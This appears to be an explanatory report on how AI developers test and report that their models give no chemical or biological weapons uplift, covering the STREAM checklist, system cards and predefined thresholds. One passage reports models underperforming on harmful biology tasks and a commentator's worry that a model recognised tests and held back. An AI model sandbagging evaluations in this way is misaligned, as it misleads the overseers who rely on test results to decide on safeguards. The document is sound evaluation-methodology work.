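# Reporting standards for findings that an AI model gives no weapons uplift

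## What a finding of no weapons uplift claims

Before releasing a new AI model, developers test it for several kinds of danger, including whether it would help someone make a weapon. Biology gets much of the attention. By July 2025, every safety framework published by a leading AI laboratory made some reference to biological risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Uplift is the extra ability that a person or group gains from a model, compared with what they could do with other available resources. Testers often conclude that a model gives no uplift, or some but too little to cross a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger protections under the developer's safety policy. Either conclusion is a negative finding.

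Developers report these findings in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's safety tests. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test some models before release. A developer that finds no dangerous uplift can release a model without the filters, access controls and protections against theft that it would otherwise apply. Outsiders usually have to rely on the published account, because repeating the tests would require a version of the model without its safeguards, which the public does not get.

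### Uplift is a comparison

Uplift is the difference between what someone can do with a model and what they could do without it, so a claim about uplift is clear only if it specifies the model, the kind of user, the task, and the other resources available to that user. A chatbot that has nothing to teach a professor of virology might help an undergraduate past several obstacles. But if the undergraduate could do just as well with a search engine and a good textbook, the chatbot has given no uplift, however alarming its answers look.

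Early research shows why a finding needs a comparison with existing tools. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which three small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. The experimenters concluded that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible, even to people with little laboratory training, but they had not checked what the students could have found on the internet. Three studies from 2024 in the same survey did check, and none reported more than a minor gain. The relevant quantity is what Peppin and colleagues call "marginal risk", the increase in risk over what existing tools already allow.

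A finding of no uplift depends on the task as much as on the baseline. Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran two experiments with apparently opposite results. In one, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and the participants with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. In the other experiment, a 2024 pilot in a real laboratory, eight people worked through basic biology protocols, and Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift. The experiments used different models as well as different tasks, so neither refutes the other. But "Claude gives no uplift" would fairly summarise what Anthropic observed in the pilot and be badly misleading about the planning trial.

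A finding of no uplift needs to specify which version of the model it covers, because companies test several versions of the same system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model that June, reports that the company ran its expert exercises and human trials on an earlier version that lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic did not directly compare that version with the final one, though it expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. A test of the public product with every filter switched on would mostly measure the filters, and would not show what the model could do for someone who got round them or stole the model.

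Some findings that sound like negative findings about uplift compare a new model only with earlier models. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models "rather than a distinct step change in biological capabilities". This is useful to know, but a new model can be no better than its predecessor and still give its users a great deal that a search engine would not.

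### Three kinds of test

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts most biological safety tests into benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. A negative result means something different for each method.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually automated, that lets testers compare models. No user takes part, so a benchmark cannot measure uplift directly. Only a low score can be reassuring, because a model that lacks the knowledge a weapon-maker needs cannot supply it. The leading models now rarely score low. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical virology that includes images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, while human experts averaged 0.221. A high score is weaker evidence of uplift than it may seem, because answering questions about a virus is very different from growing one.

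In a red-team exercise, subject experts probe the model in conversation, often by acting out an attack. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic had experts rate the uplift from 0 to 4. A 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and a 4 means rare insights that few experts in the world could offer. The biologists' median score was 2, for help that saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0.

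The negative result is that none of the experts who tried the model rated it at the level of a world-leading expert. An exercise like this has no group working without the model, so each expert judges it against their own idea of the baseline. With so few chemists, the 0 is hard to interpret. The third chemist may have been the strictest judge on the panel, or the worst at getting useful answers from the model.

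A human uplift trial, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a "controlled study", compares participants who are given the model with a control group that has ordinary resources such as internet search. When the two groups do about equally well, either the model does not help or the trial could not have shown that it does. In Anthropic's laboratory pilot, everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet, so the model had little room to improve their performance. Anthropic concluded that the pilot gave no strong evidence either way.

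Trials of this kind take a lot of effort, and developers do not run one for every model. Anthropic says it may skip them for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. A negative finding about a new model can therefore rest partly on trials of an older one.

### Who gains from a weak test

A company that wants to sell a drug has to show that it works. If the company recruits too few patients or stops the trial too soon, it can miss a real benefit and hurt its own case. Regulators have many reasons to be suspicious of a drug maker's trials, but they rarely need to worry that the company deliberately ran a weak test of whether the drug works. Side effects are different because the company would be happy to find none, and a small, short trial can easily miss them.

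Testing a model for weapons uplift resembles testing a drug for side effects, because the developer usually benefits when no effect turns up. An AI developer can then release its model sooner and with fewer restrictions. Few participants, short sessions and weak elicitation (the work of bringing out a model's best performance) make an effect harder to detect, and people take a missed effect as reassurance. Even a team acting in good faith will therefore find no uplift more often than it should if it runs a modest test under a release deadline.

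The capability a model shows can depend considerably on elicitation. In its chemistry tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model provided more capability when users supplied more expertise and elicitation. The testers also had difficulty getting the model to go beyond the published literature "without specialized prompting". Weak original thinking was one of the two limitations that Anthropic considered most disqualifying when it decided that Mythos 5 fell short of its higher threshold. If better prompting would have drawn out better ideas, part of the case for the negative finding reflects how the testers prompted the model rather than what it could do.

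A model's behaviour can also lower its scores. Even the version of Mythos 5 without safeguards sometimes considered refusing, or underperformed, on a small fraction of the harmful biology tasks. Anthropic saw the same tendency in Mythos 5.1 and believes it did not significantly affect its conclusions about either model. When GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than earlier models on some of OpenAI's biology tests, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worried that the model might have recognised the tests and held back. His worry came more from a general concern about such behaviour than from the scores.

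A developer can reduce the incentive to run weak tests by counting inconclusive results against the model, so that a weak test gains the company nothing. Anthropic has done this for its lower threshold, saying it would class Mythos 5 as dangerous at that level by default "without compelling evidence to the contrary". If a model is instead treated as below a threshold until testers show that it has crossed, a reader learns very little from the conclusion alone. To see how the test could have failed, the reader needs to know who took part, how many people there were, how long they had, how good they were at using the model, and how large an effect the test could have missed.

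### How the claims have moved

The first negative findings mostly concerned planning and access to information, with novices as a leading worry. In 2024 the research institute RAND and OpenAI each compared people using the internet alone with people who also had a chatbot, and neither reported statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without giving full statistical details. Peppin and colleagues surveyed this work at the end of 2024 and concluded that the chatbots then available did not meaningfully raise the risk of a biological attack compared with the internet. They also noted that the samples were small and that information is only an early step toward a working weapon.

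The companies' position changed in 2025. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it switched on stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. In July OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, and treated it as "High capability" in biology and chemistry (*ChatGPT agent System Card*). Neither company said it had demonstrated dangerous uplift to novices. They had stopped claiming there was none, which is a weaker statement and probably a more honest one, given how hard uplift is to test.

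Since then, negative findings have shifted to a higher threshold. Anthropic now treats its leading models as able to give people with basic training significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, a threshold it calls CB-1. It still denies that they have reached CB-2, which concerns novel weapons and whether a model could replace the few world-leading specialists a team would otherwise have to recruit.

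It has become harder to claim that a model gives no weapons uplift. In June 2026 Anthropic called its judgement on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models and placed the model near the CB-2 threshold. The strongest evidence that the model had crossed it came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist beat all three teams with a plant disease specialist on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders thought the plans would otherwise have taken between 40 and 95 working days. Anthropic weighed this against the model's shortage of original ideas and its poor strategic judgement, including a tendency to carry out plans after detecting flaws in them. It concluded that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but that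 it could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team working on a novel biological weapon and materially raise the team's chances of success. A model can therefore be below the threshold and still help with weapons work.

The September finding for Mythos 5.1 was again negative. In a similar exercise, graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists'. Anthropic restricted access to the model's more sensitive biology skills anyway. In November it kept Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 as well. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it. He suspects that a series of small improvements, each judged against the previous one, could lead to a step change that these tests do not catch in advance.

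OpenAI is in a similar position. It rates both of its GPT-6.2 models High for biological and chemical capability, so it can only claim that they fall short of the next level, Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for the two levels. Several of the newer tests have little to do with novices. One of them, Bio-Probe, uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics to test whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*).

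The situation outside biology and chemistry varies by domain. In cybersecurity, OpenAI judges that both GPT-6.2 models meet its Critical threshold, the highest on its scale, so it no longer has a negative finding at that level. Anthropic's 2025 protections covered nuclear weapons only as part of a combined category with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and the company initially focused mainly on biology.

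A negative finding about experts needs different evidence from one about novices. A claim about novices can be tested in a fairly simple trial, because there are plenty of undergraduates and the baseline is the internet. For a claim about novel weapons, the baseline is one of a handful of specialists, and the worrying users are teams with money and training. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic explained its restrictions on biology in Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5, partly by pointing to state weapons programmes that such models could accelerate. Nobody can recruit a few hundred world-leading weapons specialists, or a state programme, for a trial. Anthropic also could not test whether the biological designs that Mythos 5 produced would have worked, so its experts had to judge them on paper.

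## How much developers' reports tell outsiders

A reader can spot a weak test only if the developer describes it. Some developers publish pages of detail about their biology tests, while others have published nothing. Even the long accounts tend to leave out something basic, such as how human experts did on the same questions. In August 2025 a group of researchers proposed a checklist for measuring these gaps, called STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports).

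### The STREAM checklist

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up the checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Two of its eight authors worked at SecureBio and two at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, so they had first-hand knowledge of the work. The team found no widely used standard for documenting such tests. System cards look like scientific papers, but developers often leave out details that other scientists would need to check the results. Companies also write them on tight commercial schedules, which makes mistakes more likely.

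The closest parallel is medicine, where the CONSORT guidelines list what researchers should include when they report a clinical trial. McCaslin and colleagues write that Merck, which controlled the evidence about its drug Vioxx, obscured worrying data for five years while patients kept taking it, even though it endangered their hearts.

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What the developer should state |
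|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test bears on; which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out; an example question and answer |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions; how the testers wrote the marking scheme; who or what did the marking, and how consistently |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version; which safeguards were on; how the testers drew out the model's best performance |
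| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human comparison group were and how they scored, or why there was none and what served instead |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and its link to the evidence; what would have overturned it; a forecast; the time available to weigh the results before release; any disagreements |

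Some of the criteria are alternatives. Three apply only to tests marked by people, and three others only to tests marked by a model. Similarly, a developer either describes its human baseline or explains why it has none. At most 23 of the 28 criteria can therefore apply to any one test, and fewer apply to a plain multiple-choice test.

A developer partly satisfies a criterion by including everything on its minimum list, and fully satisfies it by adding all or most of the items on its full-credit list. A developer can still earn credit for details too sensitive to publish by showing them to an outside body that publicly vouches for them.

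A STREAM grade reflects the quality of the reporting, so a bad test can earn a high grade. A developer that asks a model ten questions from a school textbook, with a careless prompt, could score close to full marks by describing the test accurately and in full. That description still helps readers, because anyone who reads it will ignore the result. A developer that runs an excellent test but describes it in two lines gets almost no credit, and outsiders can't tell its test from the ten textbook questions.

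The first version also covers only benchmarks, not red-team exercises or human uplift trials, though McCaslin and colleagues offer some preliminary guidance on uplift trials in an appendix.

### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses the STREAM checklist to grade OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the companies could not have followed it.

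The sample probably makes the industry's reporting look better than it is. Reed and colleagues picked reports that were among the most detailed of their time, from companies that had publicly committed to testing for chemical and biological risk. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or had published one with too little about these tests to be worth grading.

For most tests, two of the three researchers graded separately and noted the passages behind each judgement. All three then met to settle disagreements, deciding a few by majority vote. Only one researcher did the first round of grading on Google's report. The researchers sent the grades to each company's safety team, invited objections and considered them before finalising the results. All three had helped to write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could grade some criteria differently.

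The headline figures describe the best that any company had done on each criterion. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one company had a test that earned at least partial credit, and for eight of those 16, some test earned full credit. No company earned any credit on the other seven.

Those figures combine the best passages of three reports, and the reporting on individual tests generally scored well below them. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, for tasks from the public LAB-Bench collection, and Google's was 5 of 19.

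The companies left out different information. Each ran some version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google printed confidence intervals for its scores but left out the scores of human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the opposite. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers learned that it did somewhat better than those models. Reed and colleagues added the missing expert scores to Google's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts took a harder version of the test. Even so, the chart with expert scores will worry readers much more than Google's original.

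OpenAI clearly explained that it had changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open-ended answers, but it did not warn readers that the easier answer format it used for the Virology Capabilities Test might hide an improvement over the previous model. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, so OpenAI was not ignoring published advice.

The companies could have supplied much of the missing information in a few sentences. The paper that introduced a public benchmark usually gives the number of questions and the scores of the experts who tried it, so a developer only has to copy them.

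### What nobody reported

Reed and colleagues single out three of the seven criteria that no company met. The simplest is that a report should include an example question. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, covering what it called "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". Without an example, a reader cannot tell whether the model had to recall a fact or plan difficult work, or whether a vague summary would have earned the mark. A low score would be far more reassuring if the questions tested recall than if they tested difficult planning.

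A developer might withhold example test questions because they could help an attacker, or because they could leak into the training data of future models and spoil the test. Reed and colleagues think publishing a single question with the sensitive parts blacked out would mostly avoid both problems. OpenAI had published partly redacted questions in its 2024 study of biological threats.

No company fully described its elicitation. Each gave only some of the details, such as the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing time, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability or because the testers failed to draw it out. Companies may have reasons to withhold these details, since effective methods for drawing out dangerous abilities could help attackers and be valuable to competitors.

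The third is a statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. This matters most for a negative finding, because a developer that has never worked out what a dangerous result would look like can explain away almost any score. OpenAI said it had thresholds of this kind for internal use but did not publish them with its results. Anthropic published a threshold for many of its individual tests but did not explain how the tests would combine into a verdict, so a reader would not know what Anthropic would conclude if a model passed four thresholds and missed six.

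Reed and colleagues would settle for a company publishing a list of results that would suggest a model was substantially more dangerous than expected, which the company could revise as it learned more. They do not think a company should have to commit to a formula, because the science of these tests is young and a company may have good reason to weigh mixed evidence case by case.

### Scores without an argument

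In their spring 2025 reports, the companies often presented strong scores and concluded that the model was below the threshold, without explaining how they reached that conclusion from the scores.

OpenAI described four biology tests of o3 and noted that one was close to saturation, the point at which models score so well that a test can no longer separate them. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat the human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. That may have been true, since answering questions well is very different from making a weapon. But OpenAI did not make that argument, and it did not say what further result would have placed o3 at the higher level. Three months later, it treated ChatGPT agent as having reached that level.

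Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" on the way to a weapon. Because of the word "completely", a model that helped with most of the hard stages would still pass. Google gave no expert scores, so a reader could not tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert or safe even if it was stronger.

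Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out dangerous help from Claude Opus 4, but that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released with it, remained below the threshold for such help. It based the conclusion about Sonnet 4 largely on that model's lower scores. Lower scores alone don't establish this, because Opus 4 could be far enough past the threshold that Sonnet 4 is past it too.

Anthropic's planning trial, described earlier, shows how hard it can be to interpret even a threshold that a company has published. Ho and Berg (2025) tried to make sense of it for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at a fivefold "total uplift", meaning that people with the model would have to score five times as much as people with only the internet. The internet group scored 25%,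 so if the scale stopped at 100%, the largest possible uplift was fourfold and no result could have reached the threshold.

Ho and Berg allow that scores on Anthropic's scale might run above 100%, but they could not check because Anthropic had not published the range. Anthropic also gave a second figure, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without making clear how the two were related. Ho and Berg worked out a formula that seemed to fit, which divides the gap between the groups' scores by the score of the group with the model. With the numbers above, that is 125 minus 25, divided by 125, or 0.8. They found this an odd way to measure uplift, since subtracting one score from the other is more natural.

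Ho and Berg accept that Anthropic may have had a good reason to keep its marking scheme private, because the scheme probably lists what a good plan contains. But they point out that companies also leave out harmless details, such as the range of a marking scale or the definition of a percentage, and that fear of helping attackers cannot explain those omissions. OpenAI, for example, described red-teaming of o3's biological safeguards without saying whether the red-teamers were experts.

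The confusing threshold did little harm in this case, because Anthropic switched on its stronger protections for Opus 4 anyway. Ho and Berg largely agreed with that decision because the evidence was too weak to rule out the danger. If a company had relied on the same threshold to justify weaker protections, the public would have had no way to notice the problem.

Ho and Berg's analysis also shows that outsiders can check a developer's claims about a test when the test is public. Anthropic wrote in its Opus 4 report that the Virology Capabilities Test was saturated because the model had passed the expert baseline. The best score by any model at the time was 43.8%, which left plenty of room for improvement, so Ho and Berg could say that Anthropic had probably made a mistake. They could not check Anthropic's private tests in the same way.

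Outsiders often learn least from the tests that companies describe best. Ho and Berg estimated that automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Outsiders can usually read example questions from the public sets and compare scores across companies. But models had already reached or passed expert level on most of them, so readers learned little from another high score. The private tests might have been more informative, but companies gave so little detail about them that Ho and Berg felt they could only take the companies' word for the results.

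OpenAI met 11 of 20 STREAM criteria on ProtocolQA, a fairly well-described test of doubtful value. Models must find errors that the test's makers inserted into published laboratory procedures. Ho and Berg question whether those errors resemble the ones people make in a real laboratory, and point out that an attacker could simply look up the correct version. OpenAI could have met all 20 criteria without reducing these weaknesses.

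### Who published what in mid-2025

Reed and colleagues looked closely at three companies. Ho and Berg looked more briefly at eight and found that half had published nothing about biological testing. The table combines the two studies.

| Developer | Models | Biological tests described | STREAM criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Ten | At most 11 of 23 on any test |
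| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | Four | 11 of 20 on ProtocolQA; 8 of 22 on long-form questions |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Five | At most 5 of 19 on any test |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Testing mentioned, no results | Not graded |
| xAI, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek | Various | None | Not graded |

Meta said it had tested Llama 4, including by red-teaming, for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, but it gave no results. xAI, which makes Grok, said in a draft safety policy that it had "examined utilizing" four biological tests. It had not said whether it ever ran them. Both companies could have run careful tests in private. The lack of a report does not show that a model gives no uplift, though readers may easily take it that way.

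In mid-2025, the public knew least about the models of the companies at the bottom of the table, and several of these companies let anyone download their models. McCaslin and colleagues consider good reporting especially important for these releases, because a company often cannot undo them. Anthropic can add a filter to Claude the day after it discovers a problem, but Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek cannot recall a model from everyone who has downloaded it.

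Outside testers filled only a few of the gaps. The UK's AI institute had tested five models in May 2024 without naming them, and the British and American institutes had published tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. RAND had covered more than 30 models over several studies, but published only three since late 2023. Companies also kept their best tests private. OpenAI's o4-mini was about as capable as Claude Opus 4, but nobody knew how it would have done in Anthropic's planning trial. If two companies publish negative findings from different private tests, an outsider cannot tell which model is more dangerous.

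Developers were not all disclosing more over time. Anthropic's biology section grew from several paragraphs in its Claude 3 report to more than ten pages in its Claude 4 report, about 15 months later. But OpenAI's biology section for o3 and o4-mini was substantially shorter than those for o1 and o3-mini. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed overall, but they had graded only one from each company, so they could not measure the change.

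Ho and Berg's list dates from June 2025, and companies that had published nothing by then may have started since. It doesn't cover what Google discloses about Gemini 4 or xAI about Grok 4.7, or how much the leading Chinese developers now disclose about the models they release for download.

### The latest system cards

OpenAI's account of GPT-6.2 is much longer than its account of o3. Turner says that biology takes up pages 7 to 22 of the system card and that several of the tests were new to him. One of these, EUREKA-Bench, measures whether a model can invent new computational methods in biology. OpenAI says it built the test because open-ended scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that nobody can anticipate. It scores the accuracy and novelty of the model's method separately, on problems ranging from enzyme behaviour to viruses that infect bacteria.

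Another new test came from an outside group, Sequitur Research, which measured how much laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra could do on its own in simulation. Readers learn that the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of its results, and that no real laboratory was involved. OpenAI calls all of these tests exploratory, including Bio-Probe, its test of predicting unpublished experiments. The label suggests that they carry limited weight in its decision to rate the model below Critical, so the reason for that rating may lie elsewhere.

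SecureBio's pre-release test of the same model provides more numbers. With the biological filters off, an early version scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra and far above the expert baseline. It scored about the same on a newer edition that SecureBio had revised to make shortcuts harder. It improved slightly on a test about human pathogens and did worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. In a separate exercise, it had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. A version without biological safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, in some cases beating the published results.

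SecureBio describes the versions it tested and which safeguards were active, plots scores from at least ten runs, and compares them with the scores of experts with doctorates. A developer needs to report all of these details for a good STREAM grade. SecureBio also warns that its question scores leave out every question the model refused to answer, so they show what the model knows. A member of the public using the ordinary product would get less help.

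OpenAI gave SecureBio access on October 26, 2026, and received preliminary findings four days later. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. One of the STREAM criteria concerns how long a company had to consider its results before release. OpenAI had four days to consider SecureBio's final report, though it had received the preliminary findings more than two weeks before release.

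Anthropic also publishes many numbers, but for its newest models, its CB-2 decisions rest mainly on the opinions of a few experts, gathered through the ratings and exercises described earlier. For Mythos 5.1, some of these may have involved fewer than ten experts, and the chemistry panel had only three.

On the published evidence, Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 looks right, since none of its experts judged the model equal to a world-leading specialist. Anthropic says it holds this conclusion "with some uncertainty", and it released Fable 5.1, the public version, with the same biological safeguards as before. Outsiders therefore have to take less on trust than they would if Anthropic had used the finding to justify removing those safeguards.

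The evidence is still thin for such an important judgement. The summary would have been very different if the panel had included one more chemist who judged the model to be as good as a world-leading expert. Anthropic could also have relied more on automated tests, but it does not appear to have added one aimed at CB-2 between May 2026, when it introduced a task on designing RNA sequences, and September, when it released Mythos 5.1. The token budget it set for the RNA task may also have been too small to show what the model can do.

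Anthropic also did not publish any outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities. It had given outside groups a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to examine for other risks, including the risk of a model acting on its own, so it was able to share a model before release. Outside testing would have been especially useful for chemistry, where a second panel could have checked the lone rating of 0.

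STREAM also covers less of the evidence now that developers rely more on expert judgement. In spring 2025, benchmarks still made up a large part of the evidence. STREAM does not cover red-team exercises or human trials, so even a perfect grade for a 2026 system card would leave the decisive part of the CB-2 case ungraded. Many of its criteria would transfer easily to expert exercises. Readers need to know how the company recruited its experts, whether they marked independently and how far they disagreed, just as they do when experts mark benchmark answers. Anthropic already reports some of this, including the split among its chemists.

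In 2025, Reed and colleagues found that every report lacked an account of what would have changed its conclusion. This gap has proved harder to close, and Mowshowitz made the same complaint about the decision on Mythos 5.2. A company could set a threshold score on a benchmark before testing begins, but for a panel of experts, someone first has to decide how many would need to be impressed, and by how much.

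## Thresholds set and registered in advance

A developer has to decide what impressing experts would prove about a model before it can decide how many experts the model would have to impress. This takes a series of linked decisions, all of which the developer can make before it sees a result.

### From a score to a claim

The developer starts with a threat model, which describes who might do harm and how, and sets a capability threshold for that threat. It then chooses tests relevant to the threshold and fixes a rule-out score for each, low enough to count as strong evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability. Finally, it sets a decision rule for what it will conclude from the combined results.

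Suppose a developer worries that its model could help a biology student make a known pathogen. The developer reasons that nobody could help the student much without being able to spot mistakes in laboratory work, so it tests the model on spotting them. McCaslin and colleagues use 60% as an illustrative rule-out score. A model that scores 35% lacks an ability it would need to help the student, while a model that scores 90% has that ability but may lack the others. Anthropic similarly describes its own test on designing RNA sequences as a "necessary but insufficient" sign of the ability it worries about.

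A rule-out score also needs a margin for luck. A model that gets 54 of 100 questions right is below 60%, but it might score higher on another 100 questions of the same kind. The usual 95% margin is about ten percentage points either way, so the model's underlying score could be as high as 64%. If the model gets 54% on 400 questions, the margin shrinks to about five points and the whole range falls below 60%. A developer should therefore say in advance whether the score itself or the top of its margin has to be under 60%.

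McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results would "rule in" a dangerous ability as well as which would rule it out. A developer might treat a score under 60% as showing that the ability is absent and a score over 85% as showing that it is present, with scores in between being inconclusive. The developer then has to say how it will treat an inconclusive score. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025, the company could release a model without stronger safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so a model with an inconclusive score did not qualify.

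A developer that runs several tests also has to deal with mixed results. McCaslin and colleagues give an example of a decision rule that depends on whether three of five conditions hold. Under that rule, a model that met two conditions was one short of a different verdict. If the developer had required all five, the same model would have been three short, and its results would have looked comfortable. The developer has to set the rule before seeing the results, because afterwards almost anyone can find a reason to treat the two conditions the model met as unimportant.

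The rule must also cover tests that produce no result. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. The survey was about how much AI speeds up AI research, which is a different danger, but the same mistake in a five-part biology rule would count a test that nobody ran as evidence of safety.

### Multipliers need a baseline

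Developers sometimes state a threshold as a multiple, as Anthropic did with the fivefold uplift in its planning trial. The effect of a fivefold gain depends on the starting chance of success, which could rise from 20% to 100%, or from 0.1% to 0.5%.

A fivefold increase in the success rate could be a jump from 20% to 100% or a much smaller change from a very low starting rate. The jump to 100% is far more alarming if the model's likely users are a single well-funded team, but the smaller change could add several successful attacks if they are thousands of amateurs. A multiple is therefore of little use unless the developer also reports the control group's results and estimates how many people might try.

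A baseline can also be tied to a year, which stops it from rising with each model release. Anthropic measures uplift on novel weapons against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework measured help to novices against the tools available in 2021.

A baseline fixed at 2023 can't be measured directly, because the control group in a trial today searches today's internet. That internet may be more helpful than the internet of 2023, so the measured gap can be smaller than the gap the policy describes. A developer that uses a fixed year should explain how it derived its claimed baseline from the control group it had.

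### A separate verdict for each threshold

A developer has to report a verdict for each threshold, because a model can reach one but not another. Anthropic has separate thresholds for known weapons (CB-1) and novel weapons (CB-2). When it released Claude Opus 5 in 2026, it treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

Anthropic has also written, in a public summary, that Claude Opus 5.5 "does not reach our higher risk thresholds" for these weapons. That statement would also be true of a model that gave an undergraduate enormous help. A headline that Opus 5.5 had "passed its biological weapons tests" would be a fair reading of the statement, but the public would learn nothing from it about how much the model helps novices.

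The two verdicts also rest on different evidence. For Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, Anthropic sorted its automated tests by threshold. Two long virology tasks, the Virology Capabilities Test, and a test about the screening of DNA orders applied to CB-1. The RNA task and another on viral shells applied to CB-2. If a developer averaged all of these together, weak results on novel design could hide strong results on known pathogens.

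Companies' lower and higher thresholds do not necessarily match. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved its High level for meaningful help to novices with known threats, which is close to CB-1. A model reached the Critical level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it could run the whole process through connected equipment without a human. Anthropic's CB-2 concerns replacing specialists on a human team. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 had a single level in this area, for uplift to people with low to medium resources that would add severe expected harm. A Google finding that a model was below that level would therefore concern roughly the danger for which Anthropic and OpenAI already apply protections to their leading models, and would provide little information about novel weapons.

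### How Anthropic reworded CB-2

A threshold's definition can also change while its name stays the same. Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2 between February and May 2026 and documented the change and the reasons for it.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, was a complete rewrite and took effect on February 24. Version 3.3 introduced the new definition on May 26, and version 3.4, dated July 8, kept it.

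| | Wording from February 2026 | Wording from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of help | The model can "significantly help" | The model can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
| Who gets it | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| How much of the work | Making or obtaining the weapon and using it | The whole process, which would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
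| Scale of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Baseline | None given | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

Anthropic had signalled the change in April, in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line. It conceded that on "a very literal reading" this model and many others already gave the relevant people significant help by making them more productive in general. But Anthropic had wanted the threshold to mark a major step, like having a world-leading expert always on call. It also argued that a model with CB-1 abilities may well speed up a capable team, so if that were enough to meet CB-2, the two thresholds would be the same and CB-2 would be meaningless.

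These points are reasonable, and the intention was not new. An earlier version of the policy referred to raising a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons programme, which is much closer to replacing specialists than to "significantly help".

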